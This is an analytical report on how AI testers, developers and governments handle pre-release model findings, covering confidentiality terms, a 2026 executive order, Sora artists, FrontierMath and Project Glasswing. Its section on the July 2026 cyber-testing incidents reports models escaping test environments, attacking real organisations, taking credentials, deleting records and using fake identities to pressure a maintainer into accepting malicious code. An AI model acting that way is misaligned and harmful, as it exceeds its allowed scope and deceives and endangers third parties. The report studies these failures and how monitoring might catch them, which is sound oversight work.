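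NIST did not publish the agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may review or block what CAISI publishes, how long CAISI must keep a finding secret, or what other agencies may do with it. AISI's terms for handling unreleased models don't appear to be public either. OpenAI's contract excerpts are incomplete, but they show more about a private tester's duties than either government has disclosed about its own.

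A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down the press release shortly after posting it, while the White House was working on an executive order about AI (Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026)).

### Back to the developer

A government tester can send findings to a developer over several months instead of delivering one report before a launch. For example, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI reported that September that the work covered the safeguards on both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI, it gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its automated safety monitors, and AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced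 its policies or retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

Access to the monitors' reasoning probably mattered a lot, because a tester who can read why a monitor caught an attack can look for the gap directly instead of guessing what to try next. Repeated contact also lets testers attack the fix. METR had about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which left little time to do this.

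The public heard about this work in general terms, after both products had launched. AISI published its own post in September 2025 on its "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. Limiting disclosure this way is reasonable for working attacks on biological safeguards, but it leaves readers dependent on OpenAI for the claim that the fixes worked.

Nothing public suggests that a developer has to act on a government tester's findings, for example by delaying a launch if the model's safeguards fail. NIST says one purpose of CAISI's agreements is to drive "voluntary product improvements".

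### To other parts of government

CAISI's findings are already inside the government, whereas a private tester bound by OpenAI's clauses may not be free to warn a regulator. Evaluators from several agencies can take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, including on how defenders can use advanced AI.

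If CAISI found that an unreleased model was unusually good at breaking into power stations' control systems, the developer could strengthen the model's refusals. Officials who protect the electricity grid could also warn operators and speed up repairs before launch. The best argument for sharing such findings within government is that the people most able to reduce the harm may not work for the developer.

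Governments carry out cyberattacks as well as defending against them, so an intelligence agency might see a tester's finding as useful for its own operations. Private evaluators don't have this difficulty. A developer would want to know whether the terms allow that use, but the terms NIST has described don't make this clear.

### To the public

AISI has published results on named commercial models since 2024, when it and its American counterpart jointly reported on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In November 2025, the month Claude Opus 4.5 launched, AISI published findings on a pre-release snapshot of the model.

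The results can be quite specific. In one test, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next highest average, at 16 steps.

AISI went further in a report of 1 December 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models compromised AISI's hardest simulated network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its top cybersecurity rating, "Critical".

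AISI also disclosed three conditions that might make the result look worse than it was. It had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup mistake had given the models more access at the start than intended. These conditions affect how worried a reader should be, because ordinary customers get a model with safeguards and a real company may have staff watching its network.

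Both models were already available to the public when the report came out. Companies that needed to improve their defences could use it, but it came too late to give the public a say in whether OpenAI should release the models. Anything AISI may have told OpenAI or British officials earlier went through the other two routes.

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's explanation that officials were increasingly worried that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and working with other agencies.

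The pause, if it took full effect, did not cover everything. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published its main findings. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* puts the model's overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Later that month CAISI and AISI published a joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model trailed the leading American closed models.

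CAISI may have published these two for an innocent reason: both models were already released, and GLM-5.2 was open-weight, so CAISI could test it without confidential access from its developer. But a government that publishes weaknesses in foreign models and not in domestic ones will give the public a lopsided picture, even if each report is accurate. Customers who see less about the weaknesses of American models might conclude that those models are safer.

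On 30 June, the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research again (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd argued that more published research would help people who build models and benchmarks. The letter also praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, so his case for openness rested partly on competition with China.

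### The executive order of 2 June 2026

A week before the Journal's report, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a testing process and a framework for working with developers.

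| Subject | What section 3 provides | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarking | A classified process for measuring advanced cyber abilities | The tests, and the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model" |
| Access | Developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days | Which version, and whether it has safeguards |
| Protection | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure | What each of these demands, and of whom |
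| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose who else gets early access | Who qualifies, and what partners must report |
| Compulsion | No authority to create a mandatory licence, permit or clearance | What happens if a developer declines |

The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to learn its model's result. The order does not require any disclosure to the public.

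Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A company could therefore give its model to the government on 1 September, to selected banks and hospitals on 1 October, and to the public some weeks later. The word "other" suggests that the government also counts as a trusted partner.

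OpenAI writes the terms for the testing firms it hires, but under the order the government designs a framework with developers and then receives their models under it. Officials' access is subject to "appropriate" protections, but developers can't use the order to enforce them because it creates no legal rights against the government or its staff. Other laws on trade secrets may help if an official leaks something. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, trade secret protection will depend on how agencies carry out the order.

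The order does not mention CAISI. It only requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. According to the Journal, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The new process is also narrower in one respect, because the classified benchmarks cover cyber abilities but not, for example, help with making biological weapons.

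### What the unpublished framework asks

The framework was due by 1 August, and a White House official said the agencies had finished on time. On 4 August, officials went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and said they wouldn't publish it. The White House still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public version seems to have appeared since.

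Outsiders therefore know about the review only through anonymous sources. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026). To be covered, a model must be closed, not open-weight, and must combine state-of-the-art abilities with national security risks. The sources said that neither of the last two terms had a clear definition. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. They want a version as close as possible to the one the company will release, which should make the findings more relevant to the public product but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

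For those given access, Axios reported these requirements:

- They must store the model in a high-security environment.
- They must keep detailed logs of who uses it.
- During the 30 days, "employees would be limited from accessing models".

It isn't clear whether the last rule covers the developer's employees or the government's. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, thought it seemed to mean the developer's staff, who would then have limited use of their own model while the government tested it. That would be a striking restriction, since developers use unreleased models in their work. But the order suggests the rule means government staff, because it lists insider risk among the protections on the government's access. The rule may therefore only limit how many officials can use the model.

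The framework was also expected to set out the nondisclosure and intellectual property rules that the order calls for. Nobody outside the process can say whether a government tester who finds a dangerous ability must tell the developer within a set time, or may tell an ally. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, which could matter to AISI because it has relied on American companies to give it unreleased models.

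Excluding open models makes some sense after release, because reviewing a model in secret does little good once anyone can download it. But the exclusion also covers open models that have not been released yet. Some companies that make open models fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

### How much should stay secret?

The strongest argument for classified testing is that it keeps the tests themselves secret. If the NSA published its cyber benchmarks, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would mean less. A foreign government could also learn which kinds of attack American officials worry about. Full records of a successful attack might help someone repeat it. Developers may also be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if they trust that its outputs will stay secret.

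None of this explains why the framework has to be secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about this, a White House official answered that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That isn't a security reason, and a rule that testers must keep access logs, for example, would be no easier to get around if it were public.

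Secrecy about the rules may also lead firms that officials did not brief to stay out of a voluntary process they know little about, a worry reported in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. After export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June, companies may not feel entirely free to decline a review.

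On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. In a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they requested its standards, requirements, structure and operating details, partly because Congress was considering its own rules for AI. They accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework. The request seems modest, since members of Congress can hardly judge whether to turn a voluntary process into law if they don't know what it involves.

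Test results are a harder case than rules. Even a score can help an attacker choose a model, and the $168 figure in AISI's report is useful to criminals as well as to companies planning their defences. But that figure is for a model with its safeguards off, which criminals can't simply buy. The companies also announce their models' cyber abilities themselves. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that AI labs have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". A "Critical" rating can also serve as advertising, and a public result from a body that sells nothing helps readers judge whether the rating is true.

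AISI's reports are fairly good evidence that a government can publish results without publishing methods. They cover American models and deal with cyberattacks, which are also the subject of the NSA's classified benchmarks. Britain may be withholding a great deal, and the public can't know how much. But the American government could also keep its tests classified and publish a short statement after each launch, giving the version it tested, the main result and any important limits. As long as access is voluntary, though, developers may favour whichever government publishes less.

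The administration has meanwhile encouraged companies to use private auditors. At the White House on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), citing Semafor, reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The reported commitments don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

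## The July 2026 testing incidents and the duty to report when a test goes wrong

In late July 2026, two testing organisations learned that AI models under test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The two were AISI and Irregular, which tests models for several developers. A tester in this position needs to tell both the developer and the people affected. No published contract or rule gave either organisation a deadline for telling anyone.

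Both were using capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure the models' full abilities, both ran them without the filters that normally block hacking.

### AISI told OpenAI six days after detection

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

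In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI wrote that the instructions named systems that were in and out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet.

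| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25 July | The evaluation and the unsanctioned activity begin |
| 28 July | AISI's security team notices unusual traffic; staff stop the runs and isolate the machines within about an hour |
| Before publication, exact dates not given | AISI tells GitHub, the code-sharing site the agents used, works with it to tell the users concerned, and contacts others affected |
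| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI, by OpenAI's account |
| 4 August | AISI and OpenAI publish |

Neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly when AISI told Anthropic, whose model took most of the actions. Anthropic did not mention AISI when it announced the Irregular cases on 30 July. It may not have known yet, or may have been leaving the announcement to AISI.

Some of the delay in telling OpenAI may have been hard to avoid. AISI had more than 212,000 messages to review, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, and may have needed days to find the one run in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. But AISI knew on 28 July that it had a security incident, and considered it serious enough to cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It could have sent a short warning that day to every developer with a model in the exercise.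 OpenAI could then have checked whether its other outside testers were using similar settings.

If OpenAI heard nothing before 3 August, it had only a day before publication and probably little influence over the text. AISI named both developers and gave separate counts for their models. A private tester bound by OpenAI's published clauses would have needed written approval before doing so. It is not publicly known whether AISI needed anyone's permission.

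### Anthropic found the fault in Irregular's environment

In the Irregular case, the first notice went from a developer to the tester. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this disclosure prompted the company to look for similar cases in 141,006 of its own test runs.

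| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cyber evaluations the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents, all involving Irregular's environment |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and tries to contact the three organisations affected; it reaches two |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models |
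| 30 July | Anthropic publishes |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes |
| Later in August | Irregular publishes its own account |

Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the environment was connected. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, Irregular had also given a fictional company a name that matched a real domain, and models from more than one developer attacked the real site. Anthropic's model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had broken into a company during an Irregular test. The date Meta learned of this does not seem to be public.

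Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and told Irregular the following Monday. Anthropic had already stopped its own tests, so its models could do no more damage there. But other developers used the same environment, and Irregular could not fix the fault until it knew about it. None of the companies has said whether another developer's model was running there that weekend. Calling Irregular on 23 July, when Anthropic first saw signs of internet access, would have been a sensible precaution even if the details later turned out to be wrong.

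The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they needed the notice to know to change passwords and close the security holes. Every day of delay left those holes open to other attackers. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published. By September, it had notified everyone affected.

Less is public about OpenAI's case. OpenAI wrote that "affected third parties were notified", without saying who told them or when. Irregular also says it made sure affected parties were told, but gives no dates.

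### Detection took much longer than notification

The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic announced in July happened in April. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January during the same partner's tests. Anthropic had missed the relevant transcripts in its July search, and staff found them in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

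A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have brought reports a few days sooner in these cases, while better monitoring could have brought them months sooner. AISI caught its incident within three days, but only through a general network security alert, because nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation as it ran.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why such events are hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Hacking tests are designed to produce attacks, so ordinary security software flags almost everything in their logs. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

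That reasonably explains why nobody picked out the bad runs, but not why nobody noticed the open connection. Before a test starts, a tester can check whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet, without reading any logs. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the incidents had different causes but a common failure: "You just don't test without monitoring."

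### Reporting one's own failure

Reporting a dangerous ability in a model makes a tester look competent, but if it reports that its own test escaped the test environment, it may lose customers or face legal claims from the people harmed. It therefore has a reason to say less or to wait.

Irregular waited to publish its account until all the customers concerned had made statements, "out of respect for their respective processes". It did not name the customers or say how many incidents there had been. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security specialists who found this inadequate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that an outsider could not check anything in the account. The Record contrasted the account with AISI's technical report, which gave the models' names, the number of incidents and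 the detection times.

AISI has no customers to protect, which probably made it easier to be candid. But its account still showed some self-interest. It described the incident as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which is generous given that its own monitoring was not built to contain the test.

Irregular also argued that the public disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward objected that a shared cause does not make them a single incident. He is right about notification, because each organisation has its own systems to repair and needs its own warning, even if one faulty setting may explain every break-in. A contract that required a tester to report "an incident" would have to define whether the term meant each break-in or the whole group with a shared cause.

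### Shared tests and confidential transcripts

A tester reporting an incident in a shared environment may have to handle several developers' confidential information, rather than one developer's as with an ordinary finding. At AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, so neither company's transcripts alone would show everything that happened. OpenAI referred to the other company only as "another lab", although AISI had named Anthropic in its own report.

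Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents had involved other developers. But a tester with strict confidentiality clauses might worry that saying even this would reveal whose unreleased models it was testing. Irregular now wants rules for sharing transcripts and other forensic evidence to be set up in advance. This seems wise, because otherwise lawyers would have to negotiate access while victims waited for answers.

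Confidentiality can also protect people affected by a test. In July, Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Protecting those organisations is a better reason for secrecy than sparing a developer embarrassment, but it doesn't prevent anyone from publishing dates and numbers.

An incident can also reveal something about the model. In its first account, in July, Anthropic described the Irregular cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the setup was more to blame than the models' tendencies. By September it had changed its mind and concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It said it had been trying to disclose quickly and should not have made such strong claims about what the models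 believed. It also reported that one model had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July.

This is a reason to keep the first notice short. The people affected need to know which systems a model reached, when, and what it took or changed. They don't need a theory of why it acted as it did, which took Anthropic weeks to develop and involved rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could report such results later, like any other finding, without delaying the warning.

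### What became binding

The incidents led Anthropic to impose conditions on how outside organisations run cyber tests of its unreleased models, but they do not appear to have led to a binding deadline for reporting a test that goes wrong.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them and had asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out:

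- Tests run without internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
- Before starting, testers have the model try to escape from the test environment under close human supervision.
- Testers confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for one elsewhere.
- Prompts tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, but "You do not have internet access" is not, since it may be false.
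- A monitor watches each run, ends it if the model goes out of scope, and alerts a human.

These would have addressed the main faults in both cases. AISI had misconfigured some prompts, which made the task seem to have no legitimate solution, and Anthropic's own prompts had contained the false claim about internet access.

In August, Anthropic said it had asked testers to commit to the practices. In September, it said partners "must meet" them before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic has not published any signed terms, so it isn't clear whether a tester who broke the practices would be in breach of contract or would only lose access. Either would be a strong incentive to comply. But after the monitor alerts someone at the testing firm, the published practices set no deadline for that person to tell Anthropic, other developers or anyone harmed.

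The review of outside testing that OpenAI announced in August may fill this gap, since it was to cover incident reporting, when to stop a test and how to handle credentials. OpenAI also said it would bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers to discuss shared practices. It does not seem to have published new terms for testers as a result.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests and better-designed exercises. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made these changes and could resume most testing. AISI had also begun scanning about 40,000 past test samples for similar behaviour. The changes are AISI's own rules, and no developer or other tester has to follow them.

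AISI also planned an independent review by METR, but had not settled the scope in August. On 23 October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Neither AISI nor METR seems to have published the independent review. METR has also signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four Irregular incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. METR also tests models itself, so it has a stake in the subject. On 31 August, it wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

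| Response | Does it bind outside testers? |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's review of testing and notification | No new terms published |
| Anthropic's practices for cyber testers | Yes, as a condition of access, but with no published deadline for reporting incidents |
| AISI's security changes | Only AISI |
| METR's planned review of the AISI incident | No |
| METR's agreement with Anthropic | Only METR, for one investigation |
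| Irregular's white paper on safe cyber testing | No; Irregular promised it without giving a date |

Governments have so far offered advice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposed working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Australian government guidance of 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells organisations to plan their response to incidents, rehearse emergency shutdowns, and avoid relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This guidance is the nearest thing testers have to a common text. Developers and testers do not appear to have agreed a shared standard of their own by early December.

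It is also unclear whether anyone reported the incidents to the authorities. In August, The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible computer misuse offences, and it did not immediately answer. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators. Developers may have separate legal duties to report incidents, but if a tester waits for the developer to report, the people affected may not be warned.

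## Artists, benchmark makers and launch publicity

Developers also give unreleased models to artists, reviewers and business partners, and some pay outsiders to build tests and later report their models' scores on them. The results can easily become part of a launch campaign. In November 2024, some artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video model, concluded that their programme was mainly for publicity.

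### The Sora leak

On 26 November, the artists put a page on Hugging Face that used their access to Sora to let anyone generate videos. They did not leak the model itself. Goldman (2024) points out in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that leaking the code and weights would have been far more damaging to OpenAI.

Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote in an open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, that OpenAI had promised them roles as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but they felt it was using them to tell the public that Sora was useful to artists. They wrote that hundreds of artists had tested for bugs and given feedback without pay. A few would win a competition to have their Sora films screened, which the signatories considered a tiny reward compared with the publicity OpenAI gained. They also wrote that OpenAI's team had to approve every output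 before an artist could share it.

OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that artists did not have to give feedback or even use the tool. It told Goldman that hundreds of artists had helped it prioritise features and safeguards, and that it would keep supporting them through grants and events. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* reports that OpenAI had also funded some artists' projects.

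About three hours after the leak, OpenAI paused access for every artist in the programme, including those who took no part in the protest. By then the public had made 217 videos, according to Elwes's *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024). OpenAI released Sora about two weeks later. It had said it wanted to engage with artists, policymakers and others first, according to ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people*.

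OpenAI's reply, as news outlets reported it, did not address the claim about approval. OpenAI said artists only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details secret during development, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI treated each clip as confidential until approving it. The programme's terms don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

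OpenAI had good reasons to review clips from a model with unfinished safeguards, since a video might show a real person or something violent. But its approval also affected what the public knew about Sora, because it had released only occasional demonstrations since February. If an artist made 40 clips and OpenAI approved the best four, viewers would see what Sora could do but not how often it failed. Nobody has shown that OpenAI rejected clips for poor quality, and the artists did not accuse it of hiding a safety problem.

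When the same people serve as red teamers and creative partners, the public record could become one-sided even if OpenAI approves every clip, because they report failures to the developer, usually in private, and show successes to an audience. By contrast, the early-access terms that OpenAI published for safety researchers the following month did not require them to get approval before sharing their work.

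### FrontierMath and the o3 announcement

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Existing models solved less than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI demonstrated its new model o3, which scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public learned of OpenAI's funding for the benchmark only when the company announced this score.

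Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch holds back. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, so OpenAI controlled when readers found out who had paid for the test. Epoch asked before the November announcement but did not get permission until shortly before the o3 announcement.

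The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many of them did not know. One contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The contractor believed that even some people named on the benchmark's paper as authors had been unaware of the funding, and that most contractors expected Epoch to keep the problems fully private and be the only one to run the test. Epoch named OpenAI as a funder in December, but did not explain OpenAI's ownership and access until after the complaint. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised.

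The mathematicians had lost the chance to refuse. Someone might write problems for an independent test but not for a company that will own them and use them on its own models. Readers also lacked information they needed to judge the score. A company with the solutions could train a model on them. It could also run the test on several versions of a model and pick the one that did best, which would inflate the score even without training on the answers. This is not evidence that OpenAI did either with o3.

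Epoch can check for memorisation using the 50 problems whose solutions it held back, because a model that had memorised solutions to the other 250 should do noticeably worse on these. But 50 problems can reveal only a large gap. A model that scored 25% on the 250 would be expected to solve 12 or 13 of the 50, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for a lower result only if the model solved about six or fewer. Epoch was still finalising the set when it published its explanation, so it could not have used the set to confirm o3's score on the day OpenAI announced it.

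Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly without waiting for complaints. It now prints a notice with its FrontierMath results, as on the page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, stating that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave Epoch $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's list of donations. Epoch also accepted a further commission from OpenAI for harder problems.

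Epoch AI has remained free to test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results. But it can't give the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI's competitors can't study them as OpenAI can. When Epoch later considered testing models before release, it worried that NDAs would prevent it from sharing what it learned.

### Reviewers, embargoes and preview terms

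Before launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI invited five software developers to its headquarters. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, was one of them. He had to sign an NDA and a video release waiver without knowing which model he would see. The five then spent a couple of paid hours trying GPT-5 while a professional crew filmed them. The video was on YouTube by launch day.

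Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* reports that OpenAI had also given a handful of reviewers early access, "as usual", and that all of them said they were pleased. OpenAI had chosen these reviewers, and the NDA prevented anyone else from offering a second opinion before launch, though the reviewers may simply have liked a good model. The public knows about the payment and the waiver because Willison discloses anything of value he receives in connection with his writing. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rule requiring the people it invites to disclose such things.

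Later that year, Willison accepted looser terms from Nvidia, the chip maker, when it sent him a small AI computer to review. Nvidia set an embargo date but did not ask for any say over his text, and he wrote that he would have refused.

By July 2026, early users were publicly discussing GPT-5.6 before its general release. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) notes that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI employees and that independent review was limited. Theo Browne, one of the five developers filmed with GPT-5, called the new model "world leading in computer use". The investor Matt Shumer called it amazing but found Anthropic's Fable 5 better at almost every task he tried, so at least one person could publish an unfavourable comparison before launch. The terms these users accepted don't seem to be public, nor does the number of people who had access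 but posted nothing.

Google publishes more of its terms, at least for business customers. Google Cloud's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* restrict customers to evaluation and testing, and forbid them to show a preview product's output to a third party without Google's written permission. The restriction on showing output resembles the rule the Sora artists described. However, Google exempts many previews, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and a version of its video model Veo, from both restrictions when customers use them through its Gemini platform.

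Google has also relaxed its terms for Co-Scientist, an AI research assistant. Google Cloud's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* (2025) required scientists to get Google's written agreement, which could be an email, before publishing work based on the tool, and to cite Google's paper. It also barred them from using Google's name to endorse their work. The current version contains none of these clauses and exempts Co-Scientist from the ban on sharing output.

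A separate Google Cloud agreement covers customers who test products before general release. Feedback is voluntary and participants should not expect to be paid, much as OpenAI said of Sora. Customers must promptly tell Google about unauthorised access to a test product, but the agreement does not require them to report a dangerous answer. Google may not publicly display a user's feedback in a form that identifies the user unless both the user and the customer consent in writing.

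Consumers can find out less before they apply to be testers. When Google recruited people in June 2026 to try unreleased Gemini app features, it did not say how many it would accept or what benefits they would get, according to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*.

### Sharing findings under Project Glasswing

Early users of a model may discover things other people urgently need to know. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and fix security flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered participants up to $100 million in free use and listed the price they would pay afterwards, so the partners were also prospective customers.

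Anthropic wrote that partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", which is not a firm duty. Anthropic itself promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Its launch announcement also presented partners' early findings. More than a month later, it told partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings at their own discretion.

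Anthropic's partners had also asked for that secrecy at the outset, according to a spokesperson quoted in Babu (2026), *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. They wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. A bank with 200 unrepaired software flaws would have good reason to keep them secret. But a contract could stop everyone else from revealing the bank's flaws and still let the bank warn another company that used the same software.

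Since May 2026, partners have been able to warn other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, the maintainers of open-source software, the media and the public, provided they follow the usual norms of coordinated disclosure. Representative Gottheimer's letter against contractual limits on such warnings probably did not cause the change. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* dates the letter to a Monday, and Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. Wider pressure may have contributed.

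Anthropic continued to use partners' results in its own publications. In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), it reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic also cited favourable results from AISI, the browser maker Mozilla and the security company XBOW. It said it was giving totals and examples rather than full details, which could help attackers before users had installed the fixes.

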